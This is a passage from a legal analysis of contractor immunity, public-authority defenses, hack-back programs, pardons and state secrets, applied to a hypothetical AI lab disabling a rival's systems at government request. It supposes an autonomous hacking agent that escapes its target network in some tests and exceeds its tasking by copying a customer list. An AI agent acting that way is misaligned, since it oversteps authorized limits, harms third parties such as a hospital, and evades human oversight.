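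*Boyle* also described cases that the defense does not cover. State law generally still applies if the government buys a stock model, or if its specifications don't mention the feature that hurt someone. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and state law.

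Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that such a defense had to come from Congress, according to Casebriefs' *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*. He pointed out that Congress had considered bills to limit contractors' liability but had not passed them. The Federal Tort Claims Act also expressly excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency, so the majority had borrowed an exception from a statute that did not apply to Sikorsky.

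Brennan's objection looks stronger than it did in 1988, because the Court has since insisted more firmly that preemption needs a constitutional or statutory basis. Hencely's lawyers argued that *Boyle* relied on a "court-divined" federal interest. The justices declined to extend *Boyle* but did not overrule it.

### From a helicopter to a war zone

Lower courts have extended *Boyle* to different degrees. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (2026), the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth has generally kept it to military equipment. Courts also disagree about whether it covers services.

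The largest extension relied on another exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which keeps the government immune from claims arising out of the military's "combatant activities" in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit used this exception to protect a defense contractor after the Navy mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. The court reasoned that in wartime encounters nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force.

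The D.C. Circuit's *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009) went much further. CACI had supplied interrogators, and Titan interpreters, to the military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Iraqis sued both, alleging that the companies' employees had abused them or their relatives. The trial judge protected Titan because its interpreters were "soldiers in all but name". He let the claims against CACI continue because its interrogators also answered to the company, which could give them advice and expected them to report abuse.

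The D.C. Circuit protected both companies. It read the combatant activities exception as a policy of eliminating tort law from the battlefield, so any state tort claim would conflict with it, regardless of what the military had ordered. The court called this "battle-field preemption". The Iraqis had argued that there could be no conflict because the government had condemned the abuse. Judge Garland, in dissent, compared the companies' contracts to the air conditioner contract.

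The court relied on *Boyle*, but this was a different defense. Sikorsky could not have built a hatch that satisfied both the contract and the father's view of Virginia law. CACI faced no such conflict, because it could have obeyed the military without abusing prisoners.

The Third and Fourth Circuits adopted similar rules, under which federal law preempted a tort claim if the contractor took part in combatant activities and the military kept command over it. The Second Circuit's rule was stricter, requiring that the military have "specifically authorized or directed" the act that caused the harm. The Congressional Research Service also found trial courts in Florida and Georgia that refused to extend the exception to contractors at all. One of them said contractors may not "bootstrap" the government's immunity.

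### The bombing at Bagram

Ahmad Nayeb worked night shifts at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. Under a program called Afghan First, the military required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as they could, partly to strengthen the local economy. The Army knew that Nayeb had once been involved with the Taliban, but approved him anyway. Fluor provided logistics on the base, and one of its subcontractors then gave him a job in the vehicle yard. The base's rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view.

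According to Oyez's *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation*, Nayeb probably smuggled explosives onto the base and built a suicide vest while working alone. He used tools he had checked out, including an electrical meter that his job did not require. One morning in November 2016, he skipped the bus that should have taken him off the base by claiming he had a class to attend. He then walked around undetected for 53 minutes and approached the start of a Veterans Day race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the vest. The explosion killed five other people and wounded seventeen. It fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled.

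Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor. Its supervisors were unsure who was responsible for Nayeb and had not adequately disciplined him for sleeping on the job. The company relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb to the exit.

Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligently supervising Nayeb, retaining him and giving him access to tools. The trial judge ruled for Fluor, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The appeals court considered it irrelevant that Fluor might have broken its instructions, because it saw the purpose of the combatant activities exception as keeping states from regulating the battlefield rather than rewarding contractors for following instructions.

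### Neither ordered nor authorized

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, found no constitutional provision or statute that expressly barred Hencely's claims. The combatant activities exception protects the government, and the Court had held decades earlier that it does not apply to suits against contractors.

Thomas then explained why *Boyle* did not protect Fluor. The decision protects a contractor that the government "has directed" to do "the very thing" at issue in the suit. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but nobody had told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Fluor could have satisfied both the Army and South Carolina law by supervising him. The Supreme Court therefore held that federal law does not preempt a claim over conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized".

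Thomas wrote that even if the combatant activities exception reflects a wider federal interest in military operations, that interest is in the military's own decisions. The Fourth Circuit had barred Hencely's claims even though it said that judging them would not require a court to evaluate military judgments.

Fluor and the Justice Department also argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government implicitly bars such suits. Thomas answered with older cases. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), a colonel who had seized a merchant's goods during the Mexican-American War had to pay for them. In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), Pennsylvania could enforce its milk prices against a company supplying an Army base during the Second World War.

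The government's support for Fluor was a little awkward because the Defense Department had told contractors in 2008 that *Boyle* protected only procurement contractors, and that they should not expect to escape responsibility for their own acts by invoking U.S. sovereignty. The government argued before the Supreme Court that federal law should preempt any claim that arose from both combatant activities and work within the scope of a contract. The majority rejected that rule too.

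The justices in *Hencely* did not find that Fluor was negligent. They assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor broke its instructions, and returned the case to the lower courts. They also did not decide how much protection a contractor gets if the government permitted an act without requiring it. The phrase "neither ordered nor authorized" suggests that permission may give some protection. But a contractor that was only permitted to do something can usually comply with state law by not doing it, so it will struggle to show the kind of conflict that *Boyle* requires.

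### The war powers dissent

Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and by Justice Kavanaugh, who had also been in the majority in *Saleh*. Alito argued that the Constitution gives the conduct of war exclusively to the federal government, so states may not substantially interfere with it. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), for example, Maryland could not tax the national bank, even though no statute expressly forbade it. Alito did not defend the Fourth Circuit's rule or think *Boyle* was the right precedent to apply.

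Alito expected the trial itself to interfere with military policy. If South Carolina law applied, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly responsible. Fluor therefore planned to blame the Army, which would not be there to defend itself. Its lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders about the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. A court might even have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because the injury happened in Afghanistan. Thomas replied that both sides had relied on South Carolina law and that American courts have long been able to apply foreign law.

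Alito is right that a jury could hardly judge Fluor's supervision of Nayeb without hearing why he was there. But his solution would protect a contractor that disobeyed the military as well as one that obeyed. The government also has a narrower remedy. It can invoke the state secrets privilege to try to keep particular secrets out of court, although Alito noted that it does so only as a last resort.

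The directed lab would gain little from Alito's view if its rival were in Texas. He distinguished *Penn Dairies* partly because the base in that case was in Pennsylvania, where state regulation posed a far lower risk to the conduct of a war. A data center outside Dallas would not be on a battlefield either.

### What remains of the wider rules

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that *Hencely* also overturned the rules in the D.C. and Third Circuits. The Second Circuit's narrower rule is in a better position because Thomas quoted with approval from *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control* (2021), where that court applied the defense only if a judge could reasonably regard the challenged act as the military's own.

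Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the change as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into the contractor's conduct. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* said contractors will have to show "a close link" between that conduct and a specific federal policy. A lab that could once have prepared its defense by documenting that it worked under military command now needs documents showing who decided on the particular act.

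If a judge rejects the Boyle defense, contractors will usually have to wait until after trial to appeal. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* notes that some circuits already followed that rule and that *GEO Group* reinforces it. It is less certain how courts will treat service contracts outside combat, and an AI lab would probably have that kind of contract.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could leave the matter to the courts, or pass a law preempting suits against contractors over combatant activities, either generally or in specified situations. Such a law could protect even contractors that broke their instructions, which would reverse *Hencely*. It could instead adopt the Court's limit, or set a stricter one by protecting only contractors that followed specific commands and did not use their own discretion. Congress could also restrict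 or abolish the protection.

Most of these options concern war, and none would obviously help a lab that disabled a computer in Texas unless Congress defined combatant activities to include cyber operations inside the United States.

### A defense against state law only

Because the *Boyle* defense is a form of preemption, it does not apply to claims under the Sherman Act or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Boyle* and *Hencely* both involved state tort claims, and the reasoning in both depends on the difference between state and federal law.

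For the directed lab, this limit matters more than any of the three conditions. Suppose an intrusion costs the start-up in Texas $40 million, and it sues under both state tort law and the federal computer crime statute. Even if the Boyle defense defeats the entire tort claim, the start-up can still recover the $40 million under the federal statute. It could have recovered that loss only once even if both claims had succeeded, so the defense may save the lab nothing on compensation.

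The defense would still have some value because Texas law allows punitive damages for malicious conduct, generally up to about twice the economic loss, while the federal statute allows only compensation. Defeating the tort claim could save the lab as much as $80 million. Although *Boyle* concerned only torts, the defense might also work against claims under Texas antitrust law or the state's computer crime statute, since both are state law. It would not protect the lab from federal prosecution.

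### An intrusion under two contracts

Suppose the Defense Department hires the lab to disable the start-up's next system. The contract names the start-up's training cluster near Dallas, identifies the software flaw the lab must use to enter it, and requires the lab to corrupt the saved copies of one model between March 1 and March 3. The department's engineers review the lab's code line by line. The lab warns them that the code might spread through the backup system, and they approve the code anyway.

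The lab carries out the plan exactly. The start-up loses $30 million when its training run fails, and another $10 million when the code spreads through the backups and destroys customers' data. It sues in tort for the full $40 million.

These facts fit the defense about as well as those of any intrusion could. The contract required the lab to damage the start-up's property, and Texas tort law prohibited it. The government had approved precise specifications, and the lab followed them and disclosed the danger it knew about. The defense could therefore cover the damage to the customers' data as well as to the training run. If the code had spread because a lab engineer opened a second way in that was not part of the plan, the lab, like Fluor, would not have the defense against the $10 million claim.

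The start-up would have two replies. The first is that *Boyle* concerned equipment, whereas the lab performed a service. This reply is not very strong, because the Court in *Boyle* saw no reason to distinguish a contractor that supplies helicopters from one that builds dikes.

The better reply is that the department had no lawful choice to protect. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), decided the same month as *Boyle*, the Supreme Court explained that officials have no discretion to depart from a course of action that a federal statute specifically prescribes. If the federal computer crime statute prohibited this intrusion, the department could not choose to order it. State and federal law would then forbid the same act and would not conflict. Even with a very detailed contract, the lab would still have to show that the intrusion was lawful under federal law, for example because it fell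 within the exception for authorized intelligence work.

Now suppose the contract names the start-up but requires the lab only to "prevent deployment" of the start-up's next system. The lab decides to break in, chooses the method, and causes the same $40 million in losses.

That instruction specifies a result and leaves the method to the contractor, like the order for an air conditioner. The lab could have tried to buy the start-up or given regulators evidence that the system was dangerous. Since it could have pursued the goal without breaking into anything, Texas law did not conflict with the contract. The defense would probably fail for the whole $40 million, even if the department was pleased with the outcome.

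The lab might answer that no one would understand "prevent deployment" to mean only writing to regulators. If emails show that an official with the necessary authority reviewed and approved the break-in beforehand, the lab has a much better argument, because the approved plan could count as the specification. A remark at a meeting that the department "doesn't need to know how" would hurt the lab, because it would show that the government had declined to make the decision that the defense exists to protect.

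### Warning about a system that its maker can't fully predict

The third condition in *Boyle* is harder to apply to AI than to a helicopter. Suppose the lab sells the Defense Department an AI agent that breaks into computer networks on its own, and the department's officers use it against the start-up. *Boyle* fits this case more naturally because the lab is now supplying a product. The agent disables the start-up's training cluster but also spreads to a hospital that rents computing capacity from the start-up. The hospital sues the lab, claiming that the agent's design was defective.

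Before delivery, the lab had run the agent 400 times in simulated networks, and in six runs the agent left the network it was supposed to attack. The lab knew of this danger and the department did not, so the lab had to disclose it. If the lab left the six runs out of its report, it would lose the defense for the harm to the hospital.

If the agent had stayed within the target in all 400 runs, however, the lab might have had nothing to warn about, because *Boyle* requires a supplier to warn only of dangers it actually knew of, not those it should have discovered. A lab could therefore meet the warning condition more easily by testing less, which is a poor incentive for a company selling software that attacks networks. The hospital could still try to show that the lab knew more than it admits. Tests of an AI agent can produce thousands of pages of records, and it is unclear whether a company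 "knows" about a failure recorded in a log that no employee has read.

The lab also knows that it cannot predict everything the agent will do. It could warn the department that the agent "may behave unexpectedly", but a court should probably give that warning little weight, because the department already knew this and the warning would not help it decide whether to use the agent near a hospital. A useful warning would include the failure rate, the conditions in which the failures occurred, and the kinds of networks the lab had not tested.

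Even a good warning may not be enough, because the lab must also meet the condition about precise specifications, and nobody specified the agent's behavior in detail. If the department required only that the agent reach its target in 95 percent of attempts, it specified the agent's performance rather than its design, as with the cooling capacity of the air conditioner.

Detailed disclosure could also help the lab here. If officials learned that the agent escaped in 1.5 percent of tests and decided the mission justified the risk, they made something like the judgment that *Boyle* protects. The hospital would answer that accepting a risk is different from requiring it. Perhaps the lab could have restricted the agent to a list of approved addresses and still met the contract. If so, state law could require that safeguard. The lab's defense would be much stronger if it had offered the restriction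 and the department had rejected it in writing because it made the agent too slow.

The approval would also cover only the version that officials had reviewed. Suppose the lab retrains the agent in April to make it faster, and the department uses the new version in May without seeing new test results. The hospital could argue that this agent no longer conformed to the approved specifications, even if it had improved on everything the lab measured.

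## Government authorization as a defense to crime

The Boyle defense displaces only state law, so it does not protect a company that federal prosecutors charge with hacking. The company would have to argue that the government authorized the hacking. Courts accept some versions of this argument, but an honest belief that officials had approved the hacking is usually not enough.

The government could still prosecute a lab for an intrusion that officials asked it to carry out. The officials who ask for an intrusion seldom decide whom to charge, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal case. If the lab broke into a rival's servers in March 2027, prosecutors could charge the lab, its engineers and its executives until March 2032, more than three years after the next presidential term begins.

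### Real authority, apparent authority and official advice

The defense of actual public authority applies when an official had the legal power to authorize an otherwise criminal act and did authorize it. For example, an informant who buys drugs in a properly approved police operation commits no crime. The defense depends on the official's actual powers, whatever the informant believed about them.

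A defendant who claims apparent authority argues that he reasonably believed an official had the power to authorize his conduct, when the official did not. The difficulty is that, under an old rule, a mistake about the law does not excuse a crime. A defendant who knows exactly who recruited him and is wrong only about what that person may authorize has made a mistake about the law.

A defendant may raise the defense of reliance on official advice, which lawyers call entrapment by estoppel, when an official wrongly told him that his conduct was lawful. Despite the name, the official need not have meant to trap anyone. The Department of Justice's *Public Authority Defense*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors, gives the example of a man with a felony conviction who bought a gun after a licensed dealer assured him that he fell within an exception. The Ninth Circuit let him rely on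 the dealer's assurance because licensed dealers give out information on gun purchases on behalf of the federal government.

Companies can use this defense too. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river should have been allowed to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it about what the law prohibited.

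Apparent authority and reliance on advice are easy to confuse, because an official who recruits someone for a job also implies that the job is legal. In the best-known case, two judges voted for the same result, one on each theory.

### The burglary of a psychiatrist's office

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A White House unit under John Ehrlichman, an assistant to President Nixon, wanted information on Ellsberg. When his psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding, refused to talk to the FBI, the unit decided to secretly copy Ellsberg's medical file.

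The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Barker* (1976) describes how the unit avoided using White House employees for the break-in. One of its members, E. Howard Hunt, was a former CIA officer who had supervised Bernard Barker during the Bay of Pigs invasion. Hunt told Barker that he now worked for an organization above the FBI and the CIA, and that the target was a traitor passing secrets to the Soviet embassy. Barker recruited Eugenio Martinez, who was still on a CIA retainer. They broke into Fielding's office that September and found no file on Ellsberg. Hunt reimbursed their expenses and paid them $100 for lost income.

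A jury convicted both men of conspiring to violate Fielding's civil rights, after the trial judge told jurors that a mistake about the legality of the break-in was no defense. The D.C. Circuit reversed 2–1 and ordered a new trial.

Judge Wilkey accepted a limited defense of apparent authority. He pointed out that nobody would convict a police officer for trusting a warrant a judge had wrongly issued, and he thought society also wants citizens to help officials who ask. A defendant would have to show facts that made his reliance on the official reasonable and a plausible legal theory that would give the official the power. Barker and Martinez had such a theory, because the Justice Department had long claimed that the President could authorize searches without a warrant in foreign espionage cases.

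Judge Merhige found this too broad and would instead excuse a defendant who reasonably relied on a statement of law by an official responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in that field. In his view, a jury could find that Ehrlichman had at least implied that the break-in was legal, and that Hunt had passed this on.

Judge Leventhal, who dissented, replied that neither defendant claimed to believe that the President or the Attorney General had approved the break-in. Martinez had conceded that the break-in might have been illegal for a "normal citizen". Leventhal also warned that officials could delegate their "dirty work" to private citizens if recruitment by an official excused the crime. He thought the trial judge had already shown enough sympathy by sentencing the men to probation.

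Leventhal's warning applies especially to an AI lab acting under government direction. A large AI company that acted on the word of an official with no power to approve its conduct could do far more damage than the few men Hunt recruited for one burglary. The recruits' defense did not help Ehrlichman, the official who had used them. The D.C. Circuit upheld his conviction in the companion appeal, *United States v. Ehrlichman* (1977).

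### Which courts accept which defense

Federal courts generally accept actual public authority as a defense. Few have followed *Barker* on apparent authority, and the Department of Justice suggests that the unusual intent requirement of the civil rights charge may explain that decision. A table of cases by the law firm Holland & Knight lists a 2011 Fifth Circuit decision, *United States v. Sariles*, as requiring actual authority and treats the First, Second, Third, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits as consistent with it. Some opinions still describe the public authority defense in terms of reasonable belief, so a defendant outside Washington, D.C. can cite some favorable language but little settled law.

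Reliance on official advice is a more widely available defense, but courts disagree about whether the official must have actual authority over the matter. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits have sometimes required it, while the Second and Seventh accept an official who reasonably appears to have it. The Second Circuit reasons that even a trained lawyer may find it extraordinarily difficult to work out which officials can authorize a crime. It restated its test in *United States v. Georgescu*, where the trial judge had let the jury consider the defense.

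The Eleventh Circuit also allows a defendant to argue that he lacked the state of mind the crime requires because he sincerely believed he was working with the government. This argument might not help the lab, because federal computer crime law punishes intentional damage without authorization, and the lab would have intended the damage. The lab would have to persuade the court that its belief that the government had approved was relevant to whether it meant to act without authorization.

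### The banker who kept reporting

James Giffen, a New York merchant banker, advised Kazakhstan on oil deals in the 1990s. In 2003 prosecutors charged him with paying the country's president and two other officials more than $80 million in bribes, much of it through secret Swiss accounts. They also alleged gifts of fur coats, speedboats and snowmobiles.

Giffen answered that he had worked with American intelligence agencies for years and had told them about the accounts. He said officials never objected and repeatedly told him to stay close to the president and keep reporting. The trial judge ruled that this could support a public authority defense, and the government appealed.

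In *United States v. Giffen* (2006), the Second Circuit dismissed the appeal as premature but explained why it doubted the defense. Giffen said he had told officials that the accounts kept money for government programs out of the Kazakh parliament's reach. He had not told them that the money was for bribes, so even an express instruction to continue what he had described would not have authorized the crimes in the indictment. A defendant who relies on an official's implicit approval must first have revealed the criminal nature of his plan "with reasonable clarity". The officials' failure to warn Giffen did not amount to approval either.

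These remarks do not bind other courts, or even the trial judge in that case, but they are good advice for a company dealing with officials who prefer not to know details. If the lab tells the Defense Department that it will "slow down" a rival and officials tell it to carry on, those officials have not approved breaking into the rival's servers.

Giffen's case ended much better for him than the opinion suggests. In 2010 he pleaded guilty only to a tax misdemeanor, and the judge did not send him to prison. Prosecutors may drop serious charges when a trial would expose an intelligence relationship, but no company can count on that.

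### The exception for government agencies

Under 18 U.S.C. 1030(f), the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency or of a federal intelligence agency. Activity covered by this exception does not violate the act, so the exception should defeat a victim's civil suit under the act as well as a prosecution. A company that proves only that an official misled it may still have to pay the victim.

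The exception mentions agencies, not companies that work for them. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) notes that no court has squarely decided whether the exception covers private firms. *Prosecuting the CIA* (Taterka, 2016) found that no court had ever interpreted the exception at all.

The argument for covering companies is that an agency can act only through people, and many of them work for contractors. If an FBI agent may lawfully copy a suspect's files, it would be odd if a technician the agent hires to copy them committed a crime. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* accordingly says that the exception arguably lets agencies deputize private firms. The argument against is that Congress protects private helpers expressly when it wants to. The federal Wiretap Act, for instance, protects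 a phone company that assists the government after receiving a court order or a written certification.

A court would probably extend the exception to a contractor that an agency closely controlled. It would be much harder to call an operation the activity "of" an agency if the lab had chosen the target, planned the intrusion and told officials afterward.

Even then, the activity must be "lawfully authorized". The exception removes one prohibition but gives no agency a new power, so the agency still needs a warrant, a statute or other source of authority for the operation. A CIA request to disable a start-up in Texas would be a poor source of authority, because the CIA's governing statute denies it law enforcement powers and internal security functions.

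### Privateers or contractors?

The Constitution lets Congress grant letters of marque and reprisal, which once licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving them for use against cybercriminals. His bill would let the President license private parties who post a bond to seize these criminals and their property outside the United States. Such a license would have a strong legal basis, since Congress can make an exception to its own hacking law.

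The administration chose to expand the role of companies without new legislation. Its March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" but, according to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, did not formally authorize companies to conduct operations.

On August 12, President Trump issued *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), a memorandum creating a program that lets vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. Each company must have a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and the department may require it to post a bond of at least $1 million. Officials from both departments must coordinate on each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If a company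 discovers that it has hit an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report the mistake.

Critics see the program as a form of privateering. Aspen Digital compares its bond with the one privateers had to post, but also reports the administration's reply that the companies are ordinary contractors working for federal law enforcement. The distinction matters for liability because a privateer would act under a license from Congress, while these companies must rely on the agencies' authority. The President cannot amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by memorandum. The program therefore depends on Section 1030(f), though the memorandum cites Section 1030 without singling out that subsection.

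The law firm Cooley warns in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) that a participant might have to litigate the scope of the exception in a civil suit. The memorandum creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. The departments had until October 11 to write operating procedures, but DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported on October 15 that payment and protections for the companies remained unresolved. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026), Bailey expects executives of companies large enough to matter to stay away while the risks are so poorly defined.

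The program allows only foreign targets, so it would not cover the directed lab's intrusion into a start-up in Texas. A foreign lab would not qualify as a target just for being a dangerous competitor. The target must be a group that commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one.

### What the TikTok letters were worth

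A company that doubts its legal defense may ask for a promise instead. Attorney General Bondi's TikTok letters are the most prominent recent example.

Bondi assured the companies on constitutional grounds that they had broken no law. The President had decided that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with his duties in national security and foreign affairs, and she read the ban as not infringing on his powers in those fields. The obvious objection is that this reading would let a President set aside almost any statute that touches foreign affairs. The Supreme Court had upheld the ban that January. A President can decide not to bring particular cases, but that doesn't make the conduct lawful.

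The sentence relinquishing the government's claims against Apple and Google is harder to dismiss, because the Attorney General can settle the government's claims and a later administration normally has to respect a settlement. But a settlement usually ends a dispute about past conduct, and each side gives something up. Apple and Google gave up nothing. The letters also covered weeks that had not yet passed, and a promise about those weeks looks more like a license to break the law than a settlement.

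A new administration could test these objections in court. A company that hosted TikTok on April 10, 2025, for example, could be sued for it until April 10, 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term. The company would argue that it had relied on the Attorney General, but the TikTok penalties were civil, and courts are very reluctant to hold the government to an official's mistake in civil cases.

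A similar letter might protect the lab better against a criminal charge. A written statement from the Attorney General that a particular intrusion was lawful would be strong evidence of official advice, at least for what the lab did after receiving it. A bare promise not to prosecute is weaker, because an official can decline to prosecute something that is plainly a crime. Courts enforce non-prosecution agreements, but typically ones that cover past conduct by a defendant who has cooperated, and they may refuse to enforce one that excuses a future crime.

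Cooper and Chertoff conclude that companies in the new hacking program would need a contract or side letter, because no doctrine gives them immunity from federal prosecution.

### Why a pardon has to come afterward

Unlike a letter, a pardon binds later administrations. The President can issue one before any charges are filed, as President Ford did for Nixon in 1974. It can also cover a company. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

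But a pardon covers only federal offenses that the recipient has already committed. If the lab breaks into the start-up's servers on March 1 and again on March 10, a pardon signed on March 5 covers only the first intrusion. One signed in February covers neither. The lab would therefore have to commit the crime first and trust the President to sign afterward. A pardon also would not stop Texas from prosecuting the lab or the start-up from suing it. (Congress can pass an immunity after the fact that reaches civil suits.)

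### An intrusion on a spoken assurance

Suppose a White House adviser calls the lab's chief executive, says that the start-up's next system is dangerous, and asks the lab to disable it. The executive asks whether this is legal, and the adviser says, "You're covered." The lab breaks into the start-up's servers near Dallas. Two years later, a new administration charges the lab in Texas.

Actual authority fails because a White House adviser has no power to authorize hacking. Section 1030(f) does not apply because no law enforcement or intelligence agency was involved. Apparent authority is not a promising defense in the Fifth Circuit after *Sariles*. Even under Judge Wilkey's test, the lab would need a plausible legal theory, and it is hard to think of one that lets the President destroy an American company's property without a statute. The lab also has a weaker excuse than Barker and Martinez,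 who were used to taking spoken orders from the CIA, because its executives have lawyers to consult.

The lab's last possible defense is that it relied on official advice. In the stricter version of this defense that Holland & Knight sets out, an official who had the power to give the advice and knew all the relevant facts must have told the defendant that the conduct was permissible, and the defendant must have reasonably relied on that. The adviser had no power to give such advice, and "you're covered" might have meant only that nobody would prosecute.

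If the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division called a lab, heard its whole plan and said it was lawful, the lab would have a serious defense, although a jury might wonder why it didn't ask for the advice in writing. The lab would also have to prove what the official said, and the official may remember the call differently. Before trial, federal rules require a defendant who claims public authority to name the agency, the official and the period when it claims to have acted under that authority.

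### An intrusion under a written tasking

Suppose instead that the FBI suspects the start-up of training its system on stolen military data. A judge issues a warrant to copy certain records from the start-up's servers. The FBI hires the lab and gives it written instructions that specify the servers, the records and the dates. An FBI agent supervises the work throughout.

The lab now has a strong claim to actual authority. Federal law allows private people to help an officer carry out a search warrant if the officer asks for help and is present, though it is unclear what presence means for a remote search. The activity is investigative, a law enforcement agency controls it, and a judge has approved it, so Section 1030(f) probably applies too.

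The result changes if the FBI also tells the lab to disable the start-up's model. A warrant to copy records does not authorize destroying property, so the FBI would need another source of authority for that part of the operation. Without one, the lab could still argue that it relied on the FBI's written advice that the whole operation was legal, and this might well defeat a federal prosecution. But its reliance would look less reasonable if its lawyers had read the warrant and noticed that it covered only copying.

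Texas prosecutors would not have to accept the FBI's advice. But states generally cannot punish federal officers for doing what federal law authorizes and their duties require. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court freed a deputy marshal whom California had charged with murder after he shot a man attacking a justice. Cooper and Chertoff think it is unclear whether this protection extends to private companies. Even if it does, it would offer little protection for destroying the model, because no federal law authorized that.

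The lab also has to stay within the tasking. If its AI agent also copied the start-up's customer list, the written approval would not cover that copying. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight is by definition outside government supervision. The lab could deny that it intended the copying, but prosecutors would ask how often the agent had exceeded its instructions in testing, and whether the lab had told the FBI.

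## Secrecy, immunity passed afterward, and indemnity

A company with no good defense may still avoid paying for what it did at the government's direction. A court might dismiss the suit because a trial would expose state secrets, Congress might pass an immunity years later, or the government might cover the company's liability. Each of these has protected companies without requiring a court to find that they had acted lawfully. They differ greatly in how much a company could have relied on them when it acted.

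### Flights for the CIA

In 2007 five foreign nationals sued Jeppesen Dataplan, an American flight-planning company. They alleged that the CIA had secretly flown them abroad for detention and torture, and that Jeppesen had planned the flights when it knew or should have known what would happen to them. A former employee swore that a manager had spoken of "torture flights" and said they paid very well. Before Jeppesen answered the complaint, the government joined the case and asked the judge to dismiss it.

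The Ninth Circuit's *Mohamed et al v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc* (2010) explains that state secrets can affect a civil suit in two ways. If the very subject of the suit is secret, courts refuse to hear it at all. That rule comes from *Totten v. United States* (1876), in which the estate of a Civil War spy sued for his unpaid salary. More often, under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the judge removes the secret evidence and the case continues without it. Even then, the judge may have to end the case if:

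- the plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secret evidence;
- the secret evidence would have given the defendant a valid defense;
- secret and public facts are so entangled that any trial would risk disclosure.

The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by six votes to five because the majority thought Jeppesen could say almost nothing in reply without revealing how the United States does or does not run covert operations. The majority ruled this way even though it was willing to assume that the men could prove their case entirely from public documents. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Federal Civil Procedure* (2011), a law journal's note on the decision.

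Judge Hawkins, writing for the dissenters, objected that nobody yet knew what Jeppesen's defenses were. He wanted the trial judge to rule on particular pieces of evidence as the parties requested them. He also noted that the accident report at issue in *Reynolds* became public in 1996 and described incompetence, not secret equipment. His objection seems strongest for the claim that Jeppesen should have known about the torture, because that claim did not obviously depend on any secret agreement.

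Jeppesen paid the men nothing, and no court decided whether it had done anything wrong. The majority suggested that the government could compensate them voluntarily or Congress could pass a private bill for their benefit.

### Why the lab cannot invoke secrecy itself

The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, and a private company can neither claim nor waive it. The head of the responsible department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. The judge must then agree that disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security, and the fact that information is classified is not enough to show this.

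Under a policy it adopted in 2009, the Justice Department will not defend a claim of privilege made to conceal violations of the law or to "restrain competition". The start-up in Texas would certainly quote that phrase. But the policy is the department's own, so a later Attorney General could change it.

Jeppesen was fortunate that the Obama administration maintained the Bush administration's claim of privilege. A new administration might drop such a claim and let the directed lab face trial.

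The privilege also applies more readily to some acts than others. In a supply cut-off, the start-up already knows who disconnected it and can prove its loss from contracts and invoices. An intrusion for an intelligence agency looks much more like the flights.

In a prosecution, by contrast, prosecutors who withhold secret information that the accused reasonably needs for a defense must drop the case, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). A lab with a real but secret authorization might therefore be safer from prosecution than from a lawsuit by its rival.

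### A secret order the company cannot show

A company that relies on a secret order may need that order as evidence. In principle, the rule about valid defenses protects the company. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) gives the example of a man who claimed the FBI had refused to hire him because of his father's politics. The FBI's actual reason was lawful but secret. The D.C. Circuit read the evidence in private and dismissed the suit.

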